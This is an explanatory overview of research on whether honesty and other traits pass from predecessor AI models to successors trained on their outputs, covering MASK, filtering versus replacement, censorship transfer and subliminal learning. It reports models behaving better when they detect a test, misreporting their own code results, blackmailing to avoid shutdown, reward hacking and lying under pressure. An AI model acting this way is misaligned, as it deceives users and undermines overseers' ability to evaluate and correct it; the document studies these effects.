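# Whether an AI system's honesty carries over to successors trained on its outputs

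## What would it mean for one AI to pass its honesty to the next?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that build them now use existing models to draft training examples for new ones, grade their answers and test them before release. The existing model is called the *predecessor*, and the later model, whose training uses its data, feedback or evaluations, is called the *successor*. Within a single experiment, researchers usually call the model that supplies the training signal the *teacher* and the model trained on it the *student*.

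Honesty here is a *trait*, a stable tendency in a model's behaviour, like flattering users or favouring owls. If it carries over from predecessor to successor, the work of making one model honest also benefits every model that follows. If it doesn't, developers have to notice that honesty has been lost and then redo the work for each new model.

### Honest, accurate, or only honest-looking

An honest model says what it believes, does not say what it disbelieves, and does not create false impressions. Honesty differs from accuracy, which means saying what is true. If a model learned the wrong date for a battle and gives that date to a student who asks, its answer is inaccurate but honest. A model that gives the right poverty rate when asked plainly is lying if it writes a much lower one into a press release because the official it is drafting for wants good news. A model can also mislead with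 true sentences, for example by reporting nine passed tests and leaving out the tenth, which failed.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lying from inaccuracy. A model lies when it states something that differs from what it believes, intending the receiver to take the statement as true. It is inaccurate when what it believes is false. Whether language models believe anything is disputed, so the paper uses a working definition of belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards a different one.

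Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that the amount of computation used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). Successors tend to be trained with more computation than their predecessors, so a test that doesn't separate honesty from accuracy will tend to show "honesty" rising from one model to the next when only knowledge has risen.

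It is hard to tell whether a model has an honest disposition or only produces responses that a grader would pass as honest. A model with the disposition tends to be honest even in unfamiliar settings and when nobody is checking. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its Claude models to have, favours "good values and judgment over strict rules", an approach that amounts to aiming for the disposition.

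A small test from November 2026 suggests that a model's outputs can look more honest than the model is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illicit shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made hardly any difference (57% against 53%). In some runs Fable 5.2 also misdescribed the numbers in its own code, plausibly enough that peralice at first suspected the graders were raising false alarms. A student trained on those write-ups would be learning from text that reads as honest but isn't. The test was a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

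### Building a successor

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). *Pretraining* sets these weights by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any document but has no consistent way of behaving as an assistant.

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers adjust a model's weights so that it learns to reproduce example responses to a set of prompts. *Distillation* trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's responses or its probabilities for each next token. In a variant called *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores its tokens.

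In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring behavior more likely. The scorer may be a program that runs tests or a *judge model*, which grades another model's responses. Sometimes a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring procedure instead of doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

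Developers mix and repeat these steps, so *base model* here means a model as it stands before the training step under study, whether it is purely pretrained or a finished chat assistant. A teacher has less honesty to add when the base model is a chat assistant that is already honest.

### Where the predecessor comes in

The most direct way for one AI to pass its honesty to the next is through training data. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) states that Claude writes many kinds of synthetic training data, including model responses and rankings of responses, and that all of it can go into training future versions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe one such process at Anthropic. To stop Claude models from misbehaving in staged dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, they had Claude write conversations in which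 a user asks for advice on an ethical problem. Claude drafted and reviewed the user's prompt, wrote a first response under instructions to follow the constitution, and then rewrote that response with the relevant passage of the constitution in view. This final rewrite accounted for most of the reduction in misconduct. Without it, the rate of misconduct after training was 19%, about nineteen times as high as with it.

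The trait in those experiments was misconduct under temptation, which overlaps with honesty only in part. Two details bear on inheritance all the same. Kutasov and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 to write the data because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the very misconduct they wanted to remove, so they were already picking a predecessor for its conduct. They had also tried a simpler method on staged dilemmas resembling the test itself. It relied on *filtering*, the deletion of training examples that show an unwanted trait. About 10,000 transcripts, every one showing an assistant that resisted the temptation, lowered misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Responses that also reasoned about values brought it down to about 3%. Apparently a student can see the right act thousands of times and pick up rather little of what lay behind it. (A developer can also use *response replacement*,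 which keeps a prompt in the training set but substitutes another model's response.)

An AI passes on less to its successor by giving feedback than by writing its training text. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), a language model judges how severe the undesirable behaviour in an attempt is, and the training procedure cuts the reward accordingly. xAI does this in environments designed to provoke the behaviour, and also as a general penalty across several environments. The successor can learn the judge's standard without seeing any of the judge's own writing, but it isn't penalised for a lie that the judge misses.

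Evaluation comes last and changes no weights. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, two investigator models were each given about 2,100 scenario instructions and ran about 4,100 investigations in total. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, which covers an earlier round, describes how the investigator simulates the user and the results of tools, and can rewind a conversation to try a different approach. A separate judge model then scores the target's behaviour. The dimensions in the September card include deceiving users, claiming to have finished a task, and leaving out facts the user would want. People then decide what to release and what to fix in the next round of training, and the predecessor influences the successor through those decisions.

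This route depends on the successor behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the November model. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the behaviour, or in which direction.

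### Measuring honesty

Nobody can compare a statement with a belief without first finding out the belief. MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, is the best-known attempt to do so at scale. Ren and colleagues assembled 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

The tester first pressures the model with a prompt that makes a false answer convenient, such as a request for a press statement on behalf of someone who would like a figure to be small. In separate conversations, the tester asks about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions adds two related questions to check whether the answers are consistent. If they aren't, the model counts as having no belief about the proposition. A judge model extracts the position taken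 in each response, and a program compares them. The statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief and as honest if it matches. Everything else, including evasive replies, goes into a third group. The tester uses ground truth only to score accuracy.

The published honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evasions and cases where the model has no belief count the same as honest answers. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, puts such evasions and missing beliefs at roughly 25% to 35% of responses across models. A successor that replaced some of its predecessor's lies with evasions would score higher without being any more candid. On a sample of 150 examples, the automated judgments matched human labels 86.4% of the time. Ren and colleagues test only for outright falsehoods, not deception by omission. They report that models' *self-reports*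 (statements about their own knowledge, conduct, goals or flaws) supported the results, with models acknowledging that they had lied.

In the 2025 paper, lie rates for ten prominent models ranged from 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2). Honesty scores on the leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, range from about 42% to 96%. Scores also vary with a model's settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72% without extended reasoning and 82% with it. Developers also use MASK, with varying strictness, to help decide which models to release. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that xAI released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, despite its own threshold of 50%, on the grounds that few people would use it as a general assistant.

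The scores of Anthropic's successive models are more relevant to inheritance. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives honesty rates of 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both lower than those of earlier models. It gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, which reversed the decline. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had a lower rate than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The training data for Mythos 5.1 included synthetic data from other models, so its predecessors' honesty did not guarantee an equal score. But far too much changes between releases to attribute the drop to bad copying.

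It isn't clear that Mythos 5.1 was less honest overall. The drop in its MASK score came from cases in which the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, steered the model towards false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. The model's reasoning identified the claim as false and labelled the request "low-harm", and the model then wrote the text anyway. MASK counts this as lying because its examples are designed to include an intent to mislead, which the test does not check for separately. In the behavioural audit, the model was rated somewhat more honest than its predecessors, with fewer false claims of finished work. A successor can apparently become more honest in one respect and less honest in another, so whether it inherited honesty may have no single answer.

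### The transfer ratio

Given a measure, the natural next step is to ask how much of the teacher's trait reached the student. The *transfer ratio* is the share of the teacher's difference from the base model that the student acquires:

transfer ratio = (student − base) / (teacher − base)

In a hypothetical example, a base model is honest in 60% of pressured conversations, the teacher in 90%, and the student, after training on the teacher's data, in 81%. The student has gained 21 of the 30 points between the base model and the teacher, so the ratio is 0.7. The ratio would be 0 if the student stayed at 60%, meaning no transfer, and 1 if it reached 90%, meaning complete transfer. A student at 96% would have a ratio of 1.2. It could exceed its teacher by chance, or because someone selected or rewrote the data to be more honest than the teacher usually is. A student that fell to 54% would have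 a ratio of −0.2 because it moved away from the teacher.

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, used a slightly more careful version. They studied the refusal of harmful requests rather than honesty. They weakened refusal in two small chat models by altering the models' internal activity, then trained students on the altered models' answers to harmless questions. Because any fine-tuning may shift a model a little, whatever the data contain, they compared each student with a control student trained on the unaltered model's answers.

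Konig and colleagues' results also show how a small denominator can make a transfer ratio misleading. With the mildest alteration, one teacher complied with 5 harmful requests out of 100, up from 4. Its student complied with 7, against 6 for the control. The transfer ratio is therefore exactly 1, which would suggest that the student fully inherited the change, but each difference is a single request. Konig and colleagues rightly call the figure unreliable. Honesty research will have the same problem with models that already score well. If the base model scores 92% on MASK and the teacher 95%, the student has only a 3-point gain to inherit, and the leaderboard's margins of error are often 1 to 3 points.

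### Inheritance or erosion

There are two opposing expectations about what such measurements should find. The first is that honesty will carry over, because imitation copies tendencies along with content, sometimes even from data unrelated to those tendencies (an effect called subliminal learning), and honesty is unlikely to be an exception. Kutasov and colleagues' work on a related trait gives this some support, since the improvements they made with model-written data persisted through later reinforcement learning. A bolder version adds that an honest predecessor would help to correct its successors. The second expectation is that honesty will decline, because students copy imperfectly and training for capability rewards results, which a model can sometimes get more easily by claiming success than by achieving it. Small losses would then compound. If every model kept nine-tenths of its teacher's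 lead over the base, about a third of the original lead would remain after ten generations. This calculation assumes a *reset* chain, in which each generation starts again from the same base model. Under *continued training*, each generation starts from the previous one's weights, so honesty is already present and disappears only if something in the new training removes it.

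## What do models inherit from ordinary responses written by another model?

A developer who trains a student on another model's answers usually wants the student to learn the teacher's skill, but it also picks up other traits. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts produced reasoning about as long as their own teacher's. Skill carried over less reliably, and the teacher with the highest benchmark score produced the student with the lowest. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) had already named this effect "passive inheritance" and looked for it in social bias, features of the writing, and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy). In 2026, researchers studied how models behave under pressure and, in one case, whether they lie.

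### Same prompts, different teachers

In June 2026 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published an informal study of why filtering so often fails to remove a trait. The team cared about fine-tuning data because, according to Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, most of what matters for safety in the company's Gemini models comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not from later stages. Deleting bad examples from the SFT data frequently failed to remove the trait, even though this finding suggests it should work.

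The study tracked date confusion, blackmail and negative emotion. Date confusion is a tendency to doubt that the year is really 2026. To measure it, the team used 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often a judge model saw such doubt. For blackmail, the team used a modified version of a staged scenario that gives a model the opportunity to blackmail someone, and it admits the scenario is highly contrived. For negative emotion, it repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and a judge rated the distress in the model's replies from 0 to 10. None of these tests measures honesty. Date confusion is a mistaken belief, so it concerns accuracy, and blackmail is misconduct under temptation.

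DeepMind considered seven reasons why a trait might survive filtering:

- Mild examples slip past the filter, and the student generalises from them to the full trait.
- The student learns subliminally, from patterns that have nothing to do with the trait.
- Pretraining has already taught the model what Gemini is like. Fine-tuning only has to tell it that it is Gemini, and the rest of the character follows.
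- The student works out from the fine-tuning data as a whole what kind of assistant would write this way, and that kind of assistant has the trait.
- The prompts don't settle how to behave in the test situation, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining.
- Some prompts distort the model no matter who answers them. A training set made up only of trick questions might do this.
- Pretraining has fixed the trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data would remove it.

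To tell these apart, the team swapped parts of two training pipelines, Gemini's and that of Olmo 3, a model with openly available training data. Gemini shows all three traits after fine-tuning and Olmo does not. The team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on a fixed set of 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and varied only the responses. One student learned from the responses in Olmo's training set, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Others learned from responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. A trait that appeared regardless of which model wrote the responses had to come from the prompts or the pretrained model, while one that appeared only with certain models' responses came from those responses.

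Date confusion and blackmail both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses and disappeared when Olmo had. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the students' scores again moved toward the teacher's. The pretrained model and the prompts were the same every time, so this is strong evidence against the idea that pretraining had fixed these two traits or that bad prompts caused them. Subliminal learning also looks unlikely, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different initial weights, and Anthropic found that the effect fails when teacher and student have different base models.

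The copying was uneven, though. Students doubted the date less often than their teachers did, but they committed blackmail more often. Copying each trait in proportion would not produce that pattern, and DeepMind thinks "something more messy is happening". The comparison with Olmo is also limited, because the fine-tuned Olmo hardly ever noticed that it had an opportunity for blackmail. It may have avoided blackmail more from a lack of ability than from restraint.

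Negative emotion fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, then stayed at about the same level regardless of which model wrote the responses. Part of it seems to come from pretraining, because Gemini still showed significantly more distress than Olmo after both had trained on Olmo's data. The rest may come from exchanges found only in Gemini's own fine-tuning set, such as frustrating ones, but DeepMind did not investigate this. The three traits showed very different patterns, which is evidence against a single "Gemini-ness" that a student either has or lacks.

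If honesty works like negative emotion, an honest teacher's responses could fail to pass it on because few ordinary requests give a model any reason to lie.

### Deletion against replacement

DeepMind then looked for the responses that passed on each trait. A judge identified 734 prompts on which Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date, and 540 on which either response involved role-play. The team trained new students, varying how they treated those prompts. The table shows the outcome, which was the same for date confusion with the date prompts and for blackmail with the role-play prompts.

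| Selected prompts (5–7% of the set) | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Present |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's responses | Present, almost unchanged |

A few hundred responses were enough to give the student the trait, and replacing them was enough to prevent it, but deleting them had almost no effect. After the deletion in the date experiment, 9,266 Gemini responses remain, none of which shows the student how to treat a date, so it extends the manner of the responses it does have. Replacement gives it a different example to follow. As DeepMind points out, replacing responses also changes the training data more than deleting them does. It is not known what in the remaining responses passes on the trait. It could be the character they jointly imply, or just milder versions of the same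 behaviour.

DeepMind thinks Gemini blackmails in the test because it tends to play along with a scenario, and that a student that picks up this tendency also picks up the blackmail. If so, filtering the data for blackmail would have missed the role-play responses that passed it on, and the link between the two was not obvious beforehand. Blackmail also passed on more easily than date confusion. When the team mixed the two sources at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, but a smaller share was enough for blackmail. Even Gemini's responses to 89 prompts that one of the models had refused to answer, under 1% of the data, increased blackmail.

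Training a model on another model's wording may reduce its capability. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared training text written by a teacher with text of matching content rewritten by the student. The teacher's wording produced stronger traits (concern for animal welfare in one experiment, self-preservation in another), but the student kept less of its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A developer who used an honest predecessor's responses to correct a successor might face the same tradeoff.

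An independent researcher repeated the work with openly available models, using 20,000 prompts from Olmo's mix and a teacher and student from different model families. For blackmail, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in almost every run. The student was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, already a chat model. Its blackmail rate rose from 4.7% to 25.8%, a transfer ratio of only about 0.22. But the contrast between deletion and replacement was still clear. Deleting the 844 prompts that involved role-play left the rate at 26.2%, while replacing their responses with those of a Qwen chat model, which itself blackmailed in 2% of runs, lowered it to 8.7%.

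Blackmail did not pass to every student. After training on the same teacher's responses, a pretrained Qwen model with 9 billion parameters blackmailed in 0–1% of runs, and a pretrained Llama with 3 billion did so in one of 30. The Llama result means little, because the model was too small to handle the scenario and nearly half of its replies ended in gibberish or stray formatting. The Qwen student did engage with the scenario. In one run it labelled the compromising emails as personal, ignored them, and sent a warning about strategy. Nobody knows why Nemotron took up the trait and Qwen did not.

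In this replication, unlike in DeepMind's study, the student did inherit negative emotion from its teacher. The teacher, Gemma 3 27B, tends to express despair when users keep correcting it. A Qwen student trained on its responses sounded more despondent than one trained on Llama's, though much less so than Gemma. Removing every response with even a trace of negative emotion did not eliminate the effect. A stricter filter, which deleted 1,988 responses instead of 1,011, lowered the average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on the ten-point scale. The researcher also deleted every response that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student then stopped identifying itself as Gemma but sounded just as despondent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a student imitates what it has read about a named model.

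### Correct answers to science questions

General chat data can reveal a trait in many ways, so a student model might be learning from traces that a person could find with enough patience. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made this much less likely by training students only on correct, worked solutions to science and other technical questions, with no harmful requests or refusals in the data.

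The trait was harm avoidance, measured with a test called ManagerBench. In the test, a model in charge of an operation has to choose between reaching its goal at a stated risk to people and giving up some of the goal to avoid the risk. For instance, a model running a delivery fleet could halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The harm-avoidance score is the share of such scenarios in which the model takes the safer option.

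Tang and Yen made two teacher models by training copies of the chat model Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios with opposite endings, so that one learned to accept harm and the other to avoid it. The harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 24.9% of scenarios, the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%, and the original model in 50.6%. The training did not significantly change the teachers' scores on knowledge, instruction-following or the refusal of harmful requests. Two of the 22 scenarios involve honesty. In one, a serious failure is labelled an anomaly in an incident report, and the model either describes the failure plainly or adopts the report's wording. The study did not measure whether honesty changed.

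All the teachers then answered the same questions, and Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 that every teacher got right at least once. They trained three smaller chat models on the solutions, with a separate student for each teacher. The scores below are for harm avoidance.

| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
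| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.0% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Two of the students became more harm-avoiding even under the harm-accepting teacher, because they had started at or below that teacher's level of harm avoidance. The fairest measure is therefore the gap between students of the two altered teachers, since this cancels out the ordinary effects of training. The teachers differed by 31 points and the three pairs of students by 28, 15 and 23 points, about half to nine-tenths as much. When Tang and Yen retrained the Qwen and Granite students with other random seeds, the gaps ranged from 17 to 28 points.

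The effect was less consistent with a second pair of teachers, made from a Mistral model. The teachers differed by 27 points, their Qwen students by 14, their Ministral students by 6, and their Granite students hardly at all. The shift also did not extend to safety in general. On two tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests, the students did not rank consistently by teacher. A student can evidently inherit one disposition without inheriting related ones, so the transfer of harm avoidance between models is only weak evidence that honesty would transfer.

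To find where chemistry solutions carry an attitude to injury risk, Tang and Yen compared the two teachers token by token. Given the same preceding text, the teachers would have chosen differently at only about 2% of positions, and the words there were bland ones such as "how", "rather" and "hold". When the students' training skipped those positions, the gap shrank by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen2.5, while skipping the same number of random positions did not reduce it appreciably. Small choices of wording therefore carry a good part of the signal, though a good part also lies elsewhere. The effect persisted in all nine combinations of student and paraphraser when another model paraphrased all the solutions.

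In two further experiments, other simple fixes failed to remove the gap. With on-policy distillation, which involves no teacher-written text, the gap was smaller but still present (about 7 points for Qwen2.5 and 9 for Granite). Later safety training on pairs of better and worse responses made all the students more harm-avoiding, but students of the harm-accepting teacher were still less so than students of the unaltered one.

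Replacing solutions in bulk did work. Tang and Yen replaced a growing share of the harm-accepting teacher's solutions with the unaltered teacher's solutions to the same questions. Qwen2.5 became statistically indistinguishable from a student of the unaltered teacher once they had replaced half the solutions, and Granite did at three-quarters. DeepMind had needed to replace only 5–7% of responses, but it knew which ones to pick, whereas science solutions have no telltale topic to show which ones to replace.

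All of these solutions were correct. This is a concern for developers because most quality control on synthetic data amounts to checking accuracy, and every solution would have passed. If honesty is passed on in the same way, a predecessor's honesty would benefit its successors even through routine technical work, and its dishonesty would harm them. These results don't show whether it is, because none of the students was tested for lying.

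### Lying on a censored topic

The open replication did include such a test. Its questions come from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026), which studies subjects that Chinese developers train their models to censor, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Casademunt and colleagues had a model write 960 questions on 12 such topics, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and reserved 90 of them for testing. They then used repeated answers from an uncensored OpenAI model to collect over 1,500 facts that a good answer might contain, and had another company's model verify them. For each response, a judge marks every fact as mentioned, left out or contradicted. The replication's lie rate is the share of facts that a model contradicts.

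A model that contradicts a fact is lying only if it knows the fact, and there is good evidence that Qwen models do. They occasionally answer the same questions correctly, and they reveal more when asked to continue a piece of text than when answering as an assistant. When Casademunt and colleagues asked the censored models to classify their own responses as true or false, they did nearly as well as an uncensored model. This dishonesty is limited to subjects on which the developer wants a particular line, and leaving a fact out does not count against the model. It is still much more closely related to honesty than blackmail or a taste for role-play is.

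The replication's teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, a newer relative of the models in that study, which contradicted about 44% of the facts. The student was the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B, made by Meta, which contradicted about 1% before training. (A pretrained Qwen would have been a poor choice, because it already showed a lot of the censorship.) The researcher had the teacher answer the 20,000 ordinary prompts, used a classifier to remove everything sensitive about China, and trained the student on the rest. The student then contradicted about 35% of the facts. The transfer ratio is

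(35 − 1) / (44 − 1) ≈ 0.79

or roughly four-fifths. The classifier had flagged only 4 of the 20,000 responses. Filtering failed here for the plainest possible reason, which is that there was almost nothing to delete.

It is unclear how a student learns to deny events in Xinjiang from text that doesn't mention them. The researcher cautions that, based on early follow-up work by others, the cause may be more general political content. If so, the student would simply be picking up how Qwen writes about governments and politics, and writing about China the same way. It would still be inheriting the denials from Qwen, but a filter for all political content might prevent that, even though a filter for China did not.

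A second reason for caution is that the replication measured what the student said, not what it believed. Llama rarely contradicted these facts before training, which suggests that it had no settled belief in the official version. But a pretrained model may also contradict few facts because few of its answers are relevant, and a small model that has just learned to answer confidently will make more mistakes of every kind. Some of the 35% could therefore be due to ignorance. A test built like MASK would help to separate ignorance from lying.

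Other models trained on the outputs of Chinese models have picked up less of their censorship. Casademunt and colleagues mention in passing that a 70-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek R1 states falsehoods significantly less often than R1 itself, possibly because the Llama was uncensored to begin with. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the AI company CTGT found no transfer when it trained a model for financial work on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The student model said there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, although its teacher claimed there was none.

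*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, posted by CTGT's founder under the name cgorlla, reports a test using 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a sensitive Chinese subject with a comparable one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. On the core political pairs, the teacher's scores for the two subjects differed by 45 points on a 100-point scale. Every student's gap was within 1 point of its base model's. The scale covers evasion and whitewashing as well as false statements, so it measures censorship more broadly than the replication's lie rate.

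These results conflict with the replication less than they appear to. CTGT's students were versions of GPT-OSS, an open-weight chat model from OpenAI that already had its own way of answering political questions, whereas the small Llama had only been pretrained and had not yet learned to respond as an assistant. CTGT's data were also few and all about finance. A commenter in the same discussion quotes the company's write-up as listing 176 on-policy examples and 181 fine-tuning responses, while the replication used 20,000 examples on all kinds of subjects. No experiment here has varied these factors one at a time, but a dishonest teacher plausibly does the most damage when its responses are many and varied and the student has few habits yet. Developers build new general-purpose assistants under those same conditions.

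The replication also tested whether the lying could be reversed. The researcher wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the 20,000, so they made up about 3% of the total. In one version, the Qwen teacher answered them, and the student's lie rate rose to about 48%, slightly above the teacher's own. In the other, Gemma 3 27B, which is honest on these subjects, answered the same prompts, and the lie rate fell to about 5%, even though the student was still learning from Qwen's responses to everything else. The transfer ratio was about 1.1 in the first version and about 0.1 in the second.

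Dishonesty on one topic has passed from one model family to another, and an honest teacher's responses on that topic almost entirely undid it. It is harder to tell how much honesty the student learned from Gemma. Gemma's answers state the facts openly, so the student may have learned what happened at Tiananmen Square but nothing about candour in general. The researcher also knew which subject to write prompts about. A developer would not know this if the predecessor model lied about something nobody had thought to test, and searching the training data would help little if only 4 responses in 20,000 touched on it. More encouragingly, Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned censored Qwen models on examples of honesty unrelated to China, such as an assistant admitting to an earlier deception, and the models became more truthful on the censored subjects too, though some false answers remained.

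## Can a trait pass through data that never mention it?

The student that learned to deny events in Xinjiang was trained on 20,000 responses in ordinary prose, which can reveal a good deal about its writer. Lists of numbers reveal much less, yet when Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained students only on such lists in *Subliminal Learning*, the students still picked up their teacher's favourite animal.

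### Owls from numbers

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports an experiment in which the teacher was a chat model with a system prompt saying that it loved owls. The researchers showed it a few numbers and asked for more, and it replied with sequences such as 285, 574, 384. A filter discarded any reply that broke a strict format, so the data contained no words. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, without the system prompt, on the remaining sequences. When they asked this student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, it chose owls 48 percentage points more often than baseline.

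Cloud and colleagues also trained a control student on sequences that the same model generated without the owl prompt. The owl teacher's student showed a far stronger preference for owls than the control did. Results were similar for other animals and several kinds of tree.

The experiments on misalignment are somewhat more relevant to honesty than those on a fondness for owls. The teacher was a model fine-tuned on insecure code, which tends to make a chat model give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Students trained on this teacher's numbers also became misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The effect also appeared when the training data were computer code or step-by-step reasoning about maths problems. For the reasoning, the researchers kept only correct solutions in which they found no sign of misalignment. Students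 trained in the same way on the outputs of well-behaved teachers did not become misaligned.

The effect gets much stronger with more data. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher an "evil" system prompt and had it write off-topic data. A control student gave unsafe answers to 2.0% of test prompts. The rate was 10.7% for students trained on 10,000 of the evil teacher's examples, 23.0% for 20,000 and 33.7% for 40,000. One student's advice for making money quickly, for example, was to run an online scam. The researchers measured harmfulness in general and did not count lies.

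Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed signs of the trait. They asked language models to spot it in the data, put examples into a model's prompt to see whether the model would pick it up, and read many sequences themselves. None of these methods worked reliably. A later reproduction, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), used a simple statistical classifier to try to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones. The classifier scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5.

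The best evidence that the numbers have no meaning related to owls is that students built on a different base model usually don't pick up the preference from them. Sequences from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. The one exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same initial weights. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version of the study published in Nature in April 2026, states the condition a little more loosely, requiring the two base models to be the same or "behaviourally matched".

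### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that partly explains this. The proof takes only a few lines when training minimises squared error.

Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's own training then changes those weights by a small amount *d*. Let *J* be the table of slopes that gives, for every output on the training data and every weight, how fast the output changes as the weight rises. Because *d* is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student now changes its weights by *s*, its error is

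½‖*Js* − *Jd*‖²

Training by gradient descent moves the weights in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. At *s* = 0, where the student begins, that direction is *JᵀJd* (*Jᵀ* is *J* with its rows and columns swapped). So the first step is η*JᵀJd*, where η is a positive number that sets the step's size. To check whether the step goes towards the teacher, take its product with *d*:

*d* · η*JᵀJd* = η‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

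A squared length is never negative, so if the step is small enough, the student moves closer to the teacher whenever their outputs on the training data differ at first, and otherwise doesn't move. This is true whether or not the data mention owls, because the choice of training data affects *J*, and the product can't be negative for any *J*.

A model with two weights and one output shows what this does and doesn't guarantee. Let *J* = (1, 2), so that the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second, and let *d* = (1, 0), so that the teacher differs only in its first weight. Then *Jd* = 1 and *JᵀJd* = (1, 2). The student's first weight moves towards the teacher's, but its second weight moves too, although the teacher's did not. If training continues until the student's outputs match the teacher's on this data, the student's weights will have changed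 by (0.2, 0.4), so its first weight will have moved only a fifth as far as the teacher's.

Whether the student has acquired the teacher's *trait* depends on how the trait relates to the weights. If the trait depends on the first weight alone, the transfer ratio is 0.2. If it depends on the first weight minus the second, the teacher scores 1 and the student −0.2, so the student's behaviour has moved further from the teacher's even though its weights have moved closer. More varied data would fix this. If the training data included a second example with slopes (2, 1), only the teacher's weights would fit both examples.

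So the theorem doesn't prove that a student will inherit honesty or any other named trait. It covers one small step towards a teacher that has changed only slightly, while real training takes thousands of larger steps. It also doesn't prove that transfer is impossible between models with different starting weights, because *d* is then large, the straight-line approximation is no longer accurate, and the theorem doesn't apply.

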